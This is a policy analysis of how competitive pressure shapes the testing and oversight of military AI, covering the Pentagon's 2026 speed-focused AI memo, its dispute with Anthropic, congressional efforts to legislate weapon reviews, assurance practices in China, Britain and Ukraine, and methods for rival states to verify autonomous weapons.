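On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy memo whose main theme is competition (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote of an "AI arms race", the phrase Scharre wants officials to stop using.

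Hegseth wrote that the United States was already ahead. He did not name a rival or estimate any rival's capabilities, though a classified annex may do so. A country that is ahead can still have reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team takes more risk when the second team is close behind. Whether this applies to the United States depends on the size of its lead, which Hegseth did not discuss.

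In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices or policies, as Hegseth did with "aligned" elsewhere in the memo. He could therefore have been telling the Pentagon either to put up with AI that sometimes pursues the wrong goal or not to wait until every office agrees.

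On either reading, Hegseth gave one answer for the whole department. In the invented race between two states, cutting tests helped a state only when the loss from an accident was below a certain level. The loss from an accident is probably below that level for a program that drafts letters, but may be far above it for one that helps choose targets. An official following the memo would need to treat the two programs differently, but Hegseth did not explain how.

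He also wanted the latest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. In 30 days, a team that ran ten trials a day could complete 300, and if the model passed them all, the team could claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need 1,000 trials a day, which is feasible if a computer can mark the answers but not if a panel of officers has to discuss each one.

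Testers would then have to start again with the next model. If a supplier released a new model every two months, testers would never have more than about two months of experience with the current one. The previous model's record would be useful only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

Hegseth's statement about testing is also ambiguous. He called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, among other things. This could mean removing obstacles that make tests slow to arrange. But his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing policies are themselves obstacles. An official who wanted to shorten a trial could easily read the statement as permission.

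To deal with these obstacles, the under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by law. The board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major programmes. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, so the board could apparently waive the senior review it requires. Hegseth did not explain how this fits with the directive's procedure, which leaves waivers to the deputy secretary. The under secretary also has to approve autonomous weapons before development, so the same official would help review risky weapons and remove obstacles to them.

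The memo also gives officials a strong incentive to be quick. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects were deploying. A manager whose project is late will have to explain the delay every month, but may never have to explain skipping a test. Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people used AI systems and how those systems affected missions, and funding decisions were to depend mainly on these measures. A weapon that failed badly might score poorly for its effect on missions, but he did not order a separate count of errors or accidents.

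### The case for moving fast

Delay can also kill people. Suppose enemy drones kill four soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would prevent half of those deaths. Testing the gun for six more months before installing it would lead to 12 deaths that it could have prevented. If the faults that the tests would find are likely to kill only three people in that time, the commander should install the gun now and keep testing it.

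In peacetime, no drones are attacking the base, so the same delay kills no one, but installing the gun early still exposes people to its faults. Hegseth told officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war". An official who did so would install the gun early even in peacetime, although the reason for hurrying applies only when drones are attacking.

A defender of the memo could reply that wars start with little warning, and that an army that waits until one starts will still have to buy the gun, train crews and work out how to use it. This is a good argument for buying guns and training crews early, but a weaker one for skipping tests, because testing leads to the fewest deaths when it is done in peacetime.

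Hegseth also argued that people learn by using a system. He wanted to give operators AI, gather their feedback "within days not years", and update it faster than an enemy could adapt. Fairly good evidence supports this argument, including the crashes of self-driving cars and the quick repair of the software that planned flights out of Kabul.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also criticised the Pentagon for its "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology and for being slow to use lessons from modern battlefields. The committee named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threat.

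But field use improves a system only if someone records what went wrong and has the authority to fix it. Patriot's faults had shown up in tests and exercises for years, and the Army still took the system to war in 2003 without fixing them. The mistakes also have to be ones that can be corrected afterward, such as a bad flight schedule, rather than irreversible ones, such as a strike on a school.

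### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also rejected models with "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon was already using on secret networks, refused to accept such terms unless they excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

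Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on February 26, 2026, that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

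The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would also keep it from working for other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

If both sides meant what they said, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide when a model is reliable enough for a weapon, but not, for now, about what Claude should do. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments should set military policy, and that commanders can't plan around a supplier who may object during a war. Anthropic can argue that it knows its model's weaknesses best and should not sell it for a job it expects the model to do badly.

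An "any lawful use" clause allows legal uses of a model even when it fails too often to be worth the risk. The law of war forbids weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The supplier gives up its veto under such a clause, so the Pentagon's own reviews and tests become the main safeguard. Hegseth had already reduced independent oversight of those tests.

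### The presidential order and the missing directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

A week later, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) released a letter in which the senator asked Hegseth six questions. He asked how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly troops, including those resulting from bad advice by decision-support software. He also asked what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare had anyone working on civilian harm.

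Gallego also raised a risk to American bases abroad. The United States needs other governments' permission to station troops in their territory and fly over it, and a host government might withdraw that permission if an American drone killed local civilians. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by feeding false signals to a hastily fielded drone. Skipping tests against deception could give a rival a way to weaken the United States without fighting it. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and requested answers by June 26.

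The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised directive appears to have been published by December 8, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it, or may still be arguing over it. In July, Just Security argued that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. A new directive would not necessarily be weaker, since it could improve safety by clarifying how to classify weapons run by AI software.

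### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

The Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress because the directive is only a policy. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. If Congress passed this provision, neither a new directive nor the Barrier Removal Board could remove the review.

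The Arms Control Association describes the bill's other main provisions. An autonomous weapon would have to record how it selected targets and let human operators supervise it, intervene and stop it. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

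Some of these rules would provide information that accident investigators have lacked. Records of target selection would help show what a weapon's software did before a strike like the one in Minab, if the rules covered that software. A repository of near misses would begin to provide the kind of counts that nobody collected for Patriot.

The requirement for supervision could be harder to meet. An army may want an autonomous drone because the enemy is jamming the link to its operator, and without that link the operator can't watch or stop the drone. If lawmakers meant constant supervision, the bill would be stricter than Directive 3000.09 and would rule out some of the weapons the Pentagon most wants. If setting a time limit and a geographical boundary before launch counts as supervision, the bill might change little.

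The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so the draft was not an attempt to slow the department down. The Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, contributed language on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Members of both parties evidently thought that stronger rules were compatible with wider use.

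The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon had just asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If the office lacked the staff for this work, it would have to rely on the armed services' own conclusions.

The House passed its own version of the defence bill on July 22, by 216 votes to 212. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass. The committee did not mention in its announcement whether this text kept the rules on autonomous weapons.

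The negotiated text responds to some of GAO's concerns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of its annual reports, and a repository for test data. Hegseth's reorganisation had eliminated the office's senior deputy directors. The office had also removed public links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, which archived the reports itself. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon over the past year, and testing was clearly among the subjects.

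### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress debated the rules, the Pentagon reorganised the people who would buy and use the weapons. In July 2026, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems and defences against them, who reports directly to senior leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On September 30, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. Replicator, the previous effort to field drones quickly, had missed its target a year earlier.

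According to a memo Vincent obtained, the Pentagon planned to consult Congress about the new command's powers by December 31, 2026, and to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the project's leaders wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

They described the command's mission as rapidly building affordable uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the United States spends on attack. Their mission statement does not mention testing or safety. Few military mission statements do, so the omission proves little, but it is consistent with the January memo's emphasis on speed.

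Who tests the drones will matter more. The Senate committee's draft would have allowed a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its commander would have been the main operational test authority for those systems, according to a PolicyRisk summary. Each armed service already runs its own operational tests, so this has some precedent. But the commander would be responsible both for getting drones into use quickly and for finding problems that could delay them. A strong operational test office that checked the commander's results would make the arrangement much safer.

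A single command could also improve testing. With one standard of evidence, the Pentagon could avoid the duplicate evaluations that Courtney described and spend the money saved on testing a drone against more kinds of jammer. It could record every service's failures in one place, so that the Navy would learn of a fault when the Army found it.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

The government pressed the Pentagon to hurry, but it has also asked AI companies for more safety checks. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls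 are due a month later.

The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic is included even though the president had ordered agencies to stop using its products seven months earlier.

The accord suggests that rivalry does not necessarily make a government abandon safety. Officials who thought every check was a waste of time would probably not have asked companies to pay for more. Outside auditors may also be more willing than employees to report a problem.

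Even so, a company audit can't replace a weapons test. An auditor might confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures. The Pentagon would still need to know how often a drone using the company's model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck in fog and under enemy jamming. That depends on the drone's cameras, software settings and crew as well as the model. The accord also leaves out Palantir, which makes Maven, and Anduril, which makes armed drones. Because the commitments are voluntary and the deadline had not yet arrived, nobody could judge in early December how thorough the audits would be.

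### Counting failures

Government documents are good evidence of what officials ordered, the reasons they gave, and how many people were available to oversee tests. But they do not yet show whether American weapons now fail more often.

A researcher might try to measure the effect of less oversight by following the roughly 90 programmes that left the operational test office's list. Suppose 5% of such weapons would normally have a serious hidden fault, and less oversight doubled the figure to 10%. The researcher would expect about nine faulty weapons instead of five. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, so even a doubling would be hard to prove. The programmes were also not a random sample, since some left the list after finishing their tests.

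The count may also be unreliable. Testers find many faults before a weapon reaches the field, so an office with fewer testers may report fewer faults even as more weapons enter service with faults. This is why the action officers' warning was about *undocumented* shortfalls. A fall in reported problems after 2025 could mean that weapons had improved or that fewer people were looking. To tell which, analysts would need records of failures in use and of how often each weapon was used. The Senate's proposed repository could provide the failure records, if it survived the negotiations.

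## How China, Britain and Ukraine assure autonomous weapons

Comparing China, Britain and Ukraine can show how governments under different kinds of pressure treat testing, which American documents alone cannot. China is a great power competing with the United States, Britain is at peace, and Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022.

| Question | China | Britain | Ukraine |
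|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a system? | Outsiders do not know | More senior officials for greater risks | Combat units choose from an official market, reportedly after a legal and ethical review |
| What evidence do they need? | Outsiders do not know, but Chinese experts have complained of weak standards | Tests across the operating envelope, a safety case where safety is at stake, and monitoring in use | Mostly results in combat |
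| Who is independent of the buyer? | Outsiders do not know | Separate verification teams, and outside advisers on policy | Unclear, because little is public about the review |
| What has changed since 2024? | New autonomous systems appeared at a parade in 2025 | New rules on AI, then a faster way to buy it | The official market opened in 2025 |

### A legal duty they share

China, Britain and Ukraine have all joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 obliges them to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law. The SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) found few other international rules that apply directly to buying weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons against the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by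 the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026).

Lawyers who review whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully depend on testing to establish what the weapon does. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 50 strikes may be lawful to use over an empty stretch of front and unlawful in a busy town, but a lawyer who doesn't know the error rate can't say where its use would be unlawful.

The figure may also go out of date quickly. Armies want to retrain recognition software on recent images from the front, and even small changes to the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing one version can take longer than a company needs to build the next. They would place legal and operational advisers inside arms companies to catch problems while they are easy to fix. This would probably save time, but the advisers would help only when the company wanted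 them to, so they could not replace a reviewer with the power to refuse a weapon.

Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. Outsiders therefore know only what each government chooses to reveal.

### Chinese experts' doubts

China reveals the least of the three, and its official definition of autonomous weapons is narrow. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that its crew could call back would not fit that description, even if it chose its targets badly.

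Chinese military journals are more informative. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The writers were mainly addressing other Chinese experts, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners.

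Many of them worried about data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI. Some authors said exercises lack the scale and intensity of battle, and a system trained on exercise data might behave differently in a war. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper. Even a real battle may not supply good data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded.

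The authors also doubted that commanders could trust the systems. They wrote about recommendations that nobody can explain, machines that people may not fully control, and neural networks that an enemy can fool with doctored inputs. Some feared that such faults would lead to civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces or an accidental war. Others pointed out that warships are hard for sensors to distinguish from civilian ships in crowded waters.

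Chinese authors complained, much as Western engineers do, that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation and that the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. They also said that China lacked common standards for these tests. They proposed standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated sites for testing uncrewed equipment. Some wanted developers to test each part of a system before the whole, for example by flying a drone alone before flying it in its swarm.

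The articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists knew about these problems, but weaker evidence about the weapons themselves. They may not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed their harshest criticism. Bresnick's method could also exaggerate the problems. He treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China was behind in it, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, but experts also recommend improving things that already work. His search terms included "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find authors who write about danger. The articles stop in 2022, before much of the recent progress in AI.

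Purchasing documents provide slightly newer evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One was for a way to control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

These requests were probably for experiments, and many of the systems may never reach a combat unit, so a short deadline does not mean that anyone skipped a test. The data included no major weapons or classified purchases, and Probasco and colleagues left most autonomous vehicles for later studies. A more worrying finding is that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. An officer who needs the software because his judgement is poor will have trouble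 noticing when the software is wrong.

The Decoder reported that China paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft in September 2025. Outsiders could not tell from the parade which office had approved them, what failure rate it had accepted, or whether its testers could have rejected them. China's testing may be better or worse than its domestic critics suggested.

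### Who signs in Britain

Britain has published much more. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets rules for military AI, from target recognition to personnel software. Staff give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
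| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other organisation in charge, which may delegate the decision |

JSP 936 advises staff to base the level of approval on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards were in place and working as intended. This is a weakness because staff make the first rating at the start of a project, when they may not have tested the safeguards. Suppose an armed drone would be a severe risk by itself, but a safeguard that keeps it inside a set area lowers the rating to moderate. The Royal Navy could then approve the drone without asking anyone more senior. If the safeguard later proves unreliable, the risk was severe all along and someone more senior should have made the decision.

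Each service or agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have appointed such an officer, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office. The officers make sure suitable procedures exist but do not test or certify systems. Project leaders manage most risks and pass the more serious ones upwards.

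JSP 936 requires engineers to analyse any dangers that the AI creates and include them in the safety case for the whole system. Testers must try the AI throughout its operating envelope, including at the edges, and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside that envelope. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones. Users must monitor the AI's performance, which is especially useful for AI agents that can change without an update. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, they must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

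The Ministry of Defence requires a level of confidence that matches the consequences of failure, but it does not specify acceptable failure rates. Staff may argue that an AI is no riskier than the person or system it replaces. This argument works for planning vehicle routes, the example in JSP 936, because planners can compare the AI's routes with human ones. It would be harder to make about choosing targets, because armies seldom know how often their own people choose wrongly.

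Some of the requirements in JSP 936 are also optional, because "must" marks a duty and "should" marks good practice. For example, large projects and those with significant ethical risk "should", but need not, have an independent ethics check. The cover note describes much of the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and staff who cannot yet comply are told to understand the risk and plan how they will. According to Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, the risk assessment toolkit is not available to the public, so outsiders know who must approve a severe risk but not how staff decide which risks are severe.

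### Has faster buying changed British practice?

In 2024 the ministry set a limit of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. In April 2026 it opened a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf products, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the old average would include equipment far more complex than off-the-shelf software. Signing a contract sooner does not necessarily shorten the tests that follow.

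JSP 936 requires monitoring throughout a system's life, but according to CSIS, the ministry has not yet turned this into concrete contract terms that suppliers must meet. If nobody has paid for the monitoring, a model may get worse without anyone noticing.

CSIS also proposes a quicker check for routine retraining and a full one for major changes, such as a new kind of model or a new operating envelope. This would save a lot of time, but someone has to decide which changes are routine. A small change in the data can have a large effect, so testers may need to examine the new model before they can tell whether it qualifies for the quicker check.

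Britain has built some of what it needs. In November 2025 the ministry launched a pilot of the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic and hostile conditions, though the Arena was not yet permanent when CSIS wrote. A 2026 handbook from the Defence AI Centre, which Whittaker summarises in *AI and Defence*, gives developers templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations. It also treats assurance as a cycle that continues after delivery.

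In *Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence called its use of responsible AI practices "formative" and named the shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge in the yearly statements. It did not publish how many systems had received each risk rating, or whether anyone had refused or halted a system. Outsiders can confirm that Britain has appointed the officers but cannot confirm whether they have changed any decisions.

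Pressure to move faster has grown. In the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members of the panel, which includes outside experts, urged the ministry to consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI. They also wanted operators to have ways to disagree with a machine. The panel had not met for about ten months, and its members asked to meet more often. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter from the defence secretary and senior leaders, is about adopting AI faster than adversaries.

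So far, the public evidence that Britain is buying faster concerns deadlines and contracts. It does not show whether systems now get more or less testing before they enter service.

### Ukraine tests in combat

A remotely piloted attack drone depends on its radio link, which often fails in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is flying low and close to enemy jammers. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. Under the American Directive 3000.09, such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous.

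Goussac and Boulanin cite a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar that put the success rate of Ukraine's drones at 10% to 20% under manual control and 70% to 80% with autonomous navigation. On average, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

These are rough estimates, and outsiders can't check the hit counts. In a fair trial, an independent observer would count results while both kinds of drone attacked similar targets under the same jamming, but combat units have other priorities. The figures will exaggerate the benefit of guidance if units save guided drones for the clearest targets, and understate it if they send them where jamming is worst.

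The benefit of guidance also depends on how often the enemy jams. If piloted drones hit 60% of the time without jamming and 10% with it, they would average 50% when the enemy jams a fifth of attacks and 15% when he jams nine-tenths. A guided drone that hit 75% of the time with or without jamming would hit one and a half times as often as piloted drones in the first case and five times as often in the second.

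Ukraine's government launched Brave1 in April 2023 to connect military units with companies and investors, and to speed up research and operational testing. Two years later, it opened an online market where units can order these drones directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each product reportedly has to pass a review against Ukrainian law, the law of war and NATO-compatible standards, but few details of the review are public. In 2024 Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to propose rules for AI in defence, because the country needed to innovate quickly.

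Much of the testing then happens at the front. A unit flies a drone and tells the maker what went wrong, and the maker sends new software. Wood and Hamilton write that Ukraine has shown that forces can adapt software and equipment within days. If a drone stops working against new Russian jammers, the unit can stop ordering it. Countermeasures can cancel a drone's advantage within months, so it might be obsolete before a traditional review finishes.

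This method has an advantage over a test range, where testers have to guess what an enemy will do. At the front, the enemy is doing his best to defeat the drone. Feedback is also quick. If an update cut the hit rate from 75% to 50%, a unit that flew 20 attacks would expect ten hits instead of 15 and would probably notice within days. Soldiers who need the drone now could die waiting for a long trial.

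Combat is much worse at revealing rare mistakes. Suppose the update also makes the drone switch from the tank its pilot picked to a passing ambulance in one attack out of 500. A unit could easily fly hundreds of attacks before this happened, and might not recognise the mistake when it did. The impact destroys the drone's camera, and the pilot may already have lost the picture, since the guidance is designed for that situation. Unless another drone is filming, the unit may record the attack as a miss.

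The soldiers who choose the drones directly suffer from only some of the failures. When a drone misses a tank, they are in danger and have every reason to complain. Failures can also harm civilians near the front, who do not order from the market. Many of these civilians are Ukraine's own citizens, which gives its government more reason to care about them than an army fighting abroad might have. But the government still needs someone to find out what happened and report it. It could cheaply improve the record of strikes by having each drone transmit its chosen target for as long as the link lasts, and by filming a random sample of strikes from a second drone.

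### Does stronger pressure go with weaker assurance?

Ukraine faces the most pressure and has the lightest known formal checks, while Britain, which is at peace, has detailed published rules. The United States, which competes with China but is not fighting for survival, kept Directive 3000.09 but cut its operational test office. This is roughly what one would expect if pressure weakened assurance.

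The ranking is open to dispute. Britain has detailed rules but too few qualified people to apply them. The American test office is still legally independent after its cuts, so someone who cared most about independence might rank the United States above Britain. Ukraine probably has better evidence than either about whether its drones work under Russian jamming. Nobody outside China can rank China.

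Even a clear ranking of the three states would be weak evidence that pressure affects assurance. If it had no effect, they would still fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance. The states also buy different systems. A cheap drone without a crew needs less testing than a fighter aircraft, so Ukraine might reasonably use lighter checks for its drones even in peacetime. Britain may look more careful than China partly because it publishes its rules.

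Goussac and Boulanin compared Ukraine, the United States and Britain as examples of different approaches, not as a representative sample of states. They found it hard to establish how states that speed up procurement carry out their promises about responsible AI. They had already used interviews and a closed workshop as well as public documents, so reading more official policies would probably not settle the question.

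Changes within one country are somewhat more informative, because its laws and habits of secrecy usually change slowly, but they are also mixed. American officials became more worried about China between 2012 and 2023 and kept their weapon reviews. Britain published JSP 936 during the war in Ukraine and opened its three-month buying route 17 months later.

A better comparison would record what several armies each required before using the same type of drone. For example, if Britain bought a guided drone that Ukraine had already flown in thousands of attacks, British testers could look for the rare errors that Ukrainian units had missed.

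## Whether rival states can check each other's systems

Britain could study the record of Ukraine's drones because the two countries are on the same side. Rivals might gain even more from seeing each other's test results, since a government that knew its rival was testing carefully would have less reason to cut its own tests short. But each side would have to prove its results were genuine without showing how to defeat its weapons.

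### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors are good at finding large objects that a state can't quickly change. If a state secretly fits 50 of its 1,000 missiles with banned warheads, inspectors who open 30 missiles at random have about a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

Autonomy, by contrast, is mostly software. Before inspectors arrived, a state could load all 1,000 of its drones with software that waits for an operator's approval to attack. The inspectors could examine every drone and find nothing wrong, and after they left, the state could load software that attacks without approval. Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes several ways to inspect military AI in *AI Verification*, but accepts that an inspection gives certainty only "in the very short term".

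Civilian products make rival systems harder to check. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military uses of a technology without losing valuable civilian ones. A farm drone that follows a tractor needs much the same tracking software as an armed drone that follows a truck.

Test records are also risky to share. A drone might, for example, misidentify any truck with a certain reflective panel on its roof. The full record would show a rival that it could fool the drone by fitting these panels to its trucks. The owner could leave out those trials, but then the record would make the drone look better than it is without the rival knowing.

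Physical measurements have sometimes let rival states check each other's weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers have no comparable measurement of an AI model that experts everywhere would accept as proof of how it will behave, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026). Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argues that AI researchers should lead the work of developing one.

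### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn other things, such as where a base is weakest. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by using what it learned to attack or outbuild the other.

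An invented example follows the logic of their model. A state has promised not to build a certain weapon. It would lose 2 points by trying to build the weapon secretly, and would have a 20% chance of succeeding before the next inspection and gaining 100 points. Cheating therefore gains it 18 points on average, not counting the agreement. The agreement is worth 40 points, which the state loses if the other side catches it or if the weapon appears. With no chance of being caught early, its expected loss is only 8 points (20% of 40), so it cheats. Once the chance of early detection reaches about 31%, the expected loss is 18 points, and the state no longer gains by cheating.

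Suppose spies and satellites provide a 10% chance of detecting a violation, and the agreement needs at least 31%. Inspections could raise the chance, but each rise of 10 percentage points also gives the inspecting side a military advantage worth 5 points, and that side will break the agreement if its advantage exceeds 15. Inspections can therefore raise detection to 40% before the inspecting side would break the agreement, so any level between 31% and 40% would work. If each rise gave the inspecting side 10 points instead of 5, the limit would be 25%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

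Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement that suited both, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be no better off than without an agreement, and both sides would have saved the cost of arming until then.

The historical cases support the argument fairly well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

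The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending fear of inspectors caused. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may have had more than one reason to keep inspectors out. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object mainly because the inspections a rival will accept are too weak.

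Autonomous weapons are hard to inspect safely. Inspections have to be most intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian products, and they are most dangerous when it sits beside other secrets. A drone's targeting software meets all of these conditions. Better technology may not help much. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, AI would help inspectors detect more cheating but also learn more secrets from the same visit.

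In the models where information makes a race safer or more dangerous, that information is about how capable or careful the rival is. The states Coe and Vaynman describe worry instead about information that would help an enemy win a war.

### What each method could catch

Declarations require fewer resources than any other method. Each state would list its autonomous weapons and describe what they may do without an operator. A declaration proves little by itself, but rivals can compare it with events. If a state declares that none of its drones can choose targets and one then does so after losing its radio link, rivals can ask for an explanation. The easy way to cheat is to leave a weapon off the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a 2023 study of how well nuclear inspections have worked, found that an earlier inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared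 ones. Even so, every weapons programme involved was exposed by other means or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

In an observed test, the rival's officers would watch a drone perform. They might choose the scenarios on the day so that the owner couldn't rehearse. The test could show that the drone can wait for approval, but not that it always will, since the owner could install special software for the visit. The owner would also worry about what the officers learned from the drone's mistakes.

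A sealed log would record each attack as it happened. The drone would store the time, the target image and the operator's approval, then calculate a hash of the record, a short string of characters that identifies it. Changing one letter of the record would produce a completely different hash. If each record contained the hash of the one before, nobody could remove a record from the middle without the removal being detectable. The owner would send the rival only the hashes, and would show it a record only if an attack caused a dispute.

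Such a log could show that nobody had altered the records after a strike on a school, but not that the records were true when they were made. A program rather than a person might have pressed the approval button, or the attack might have come from a second drone that kept no log. The rival would also learn how often the drones were fighting, even if it received only a stream of hashes.

Hashes could also help prove which software a drone is running. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors first read only the code that releases the weapon and the checkpoint that controls which commands can reach that code. If the order to fire can come only from the operator's link, the inspectors don't need to see how the drone navigates or recognises targets. They would then record a hash of the approved software. A device on the drone could recalculate the hash from time to time and broadcast it.

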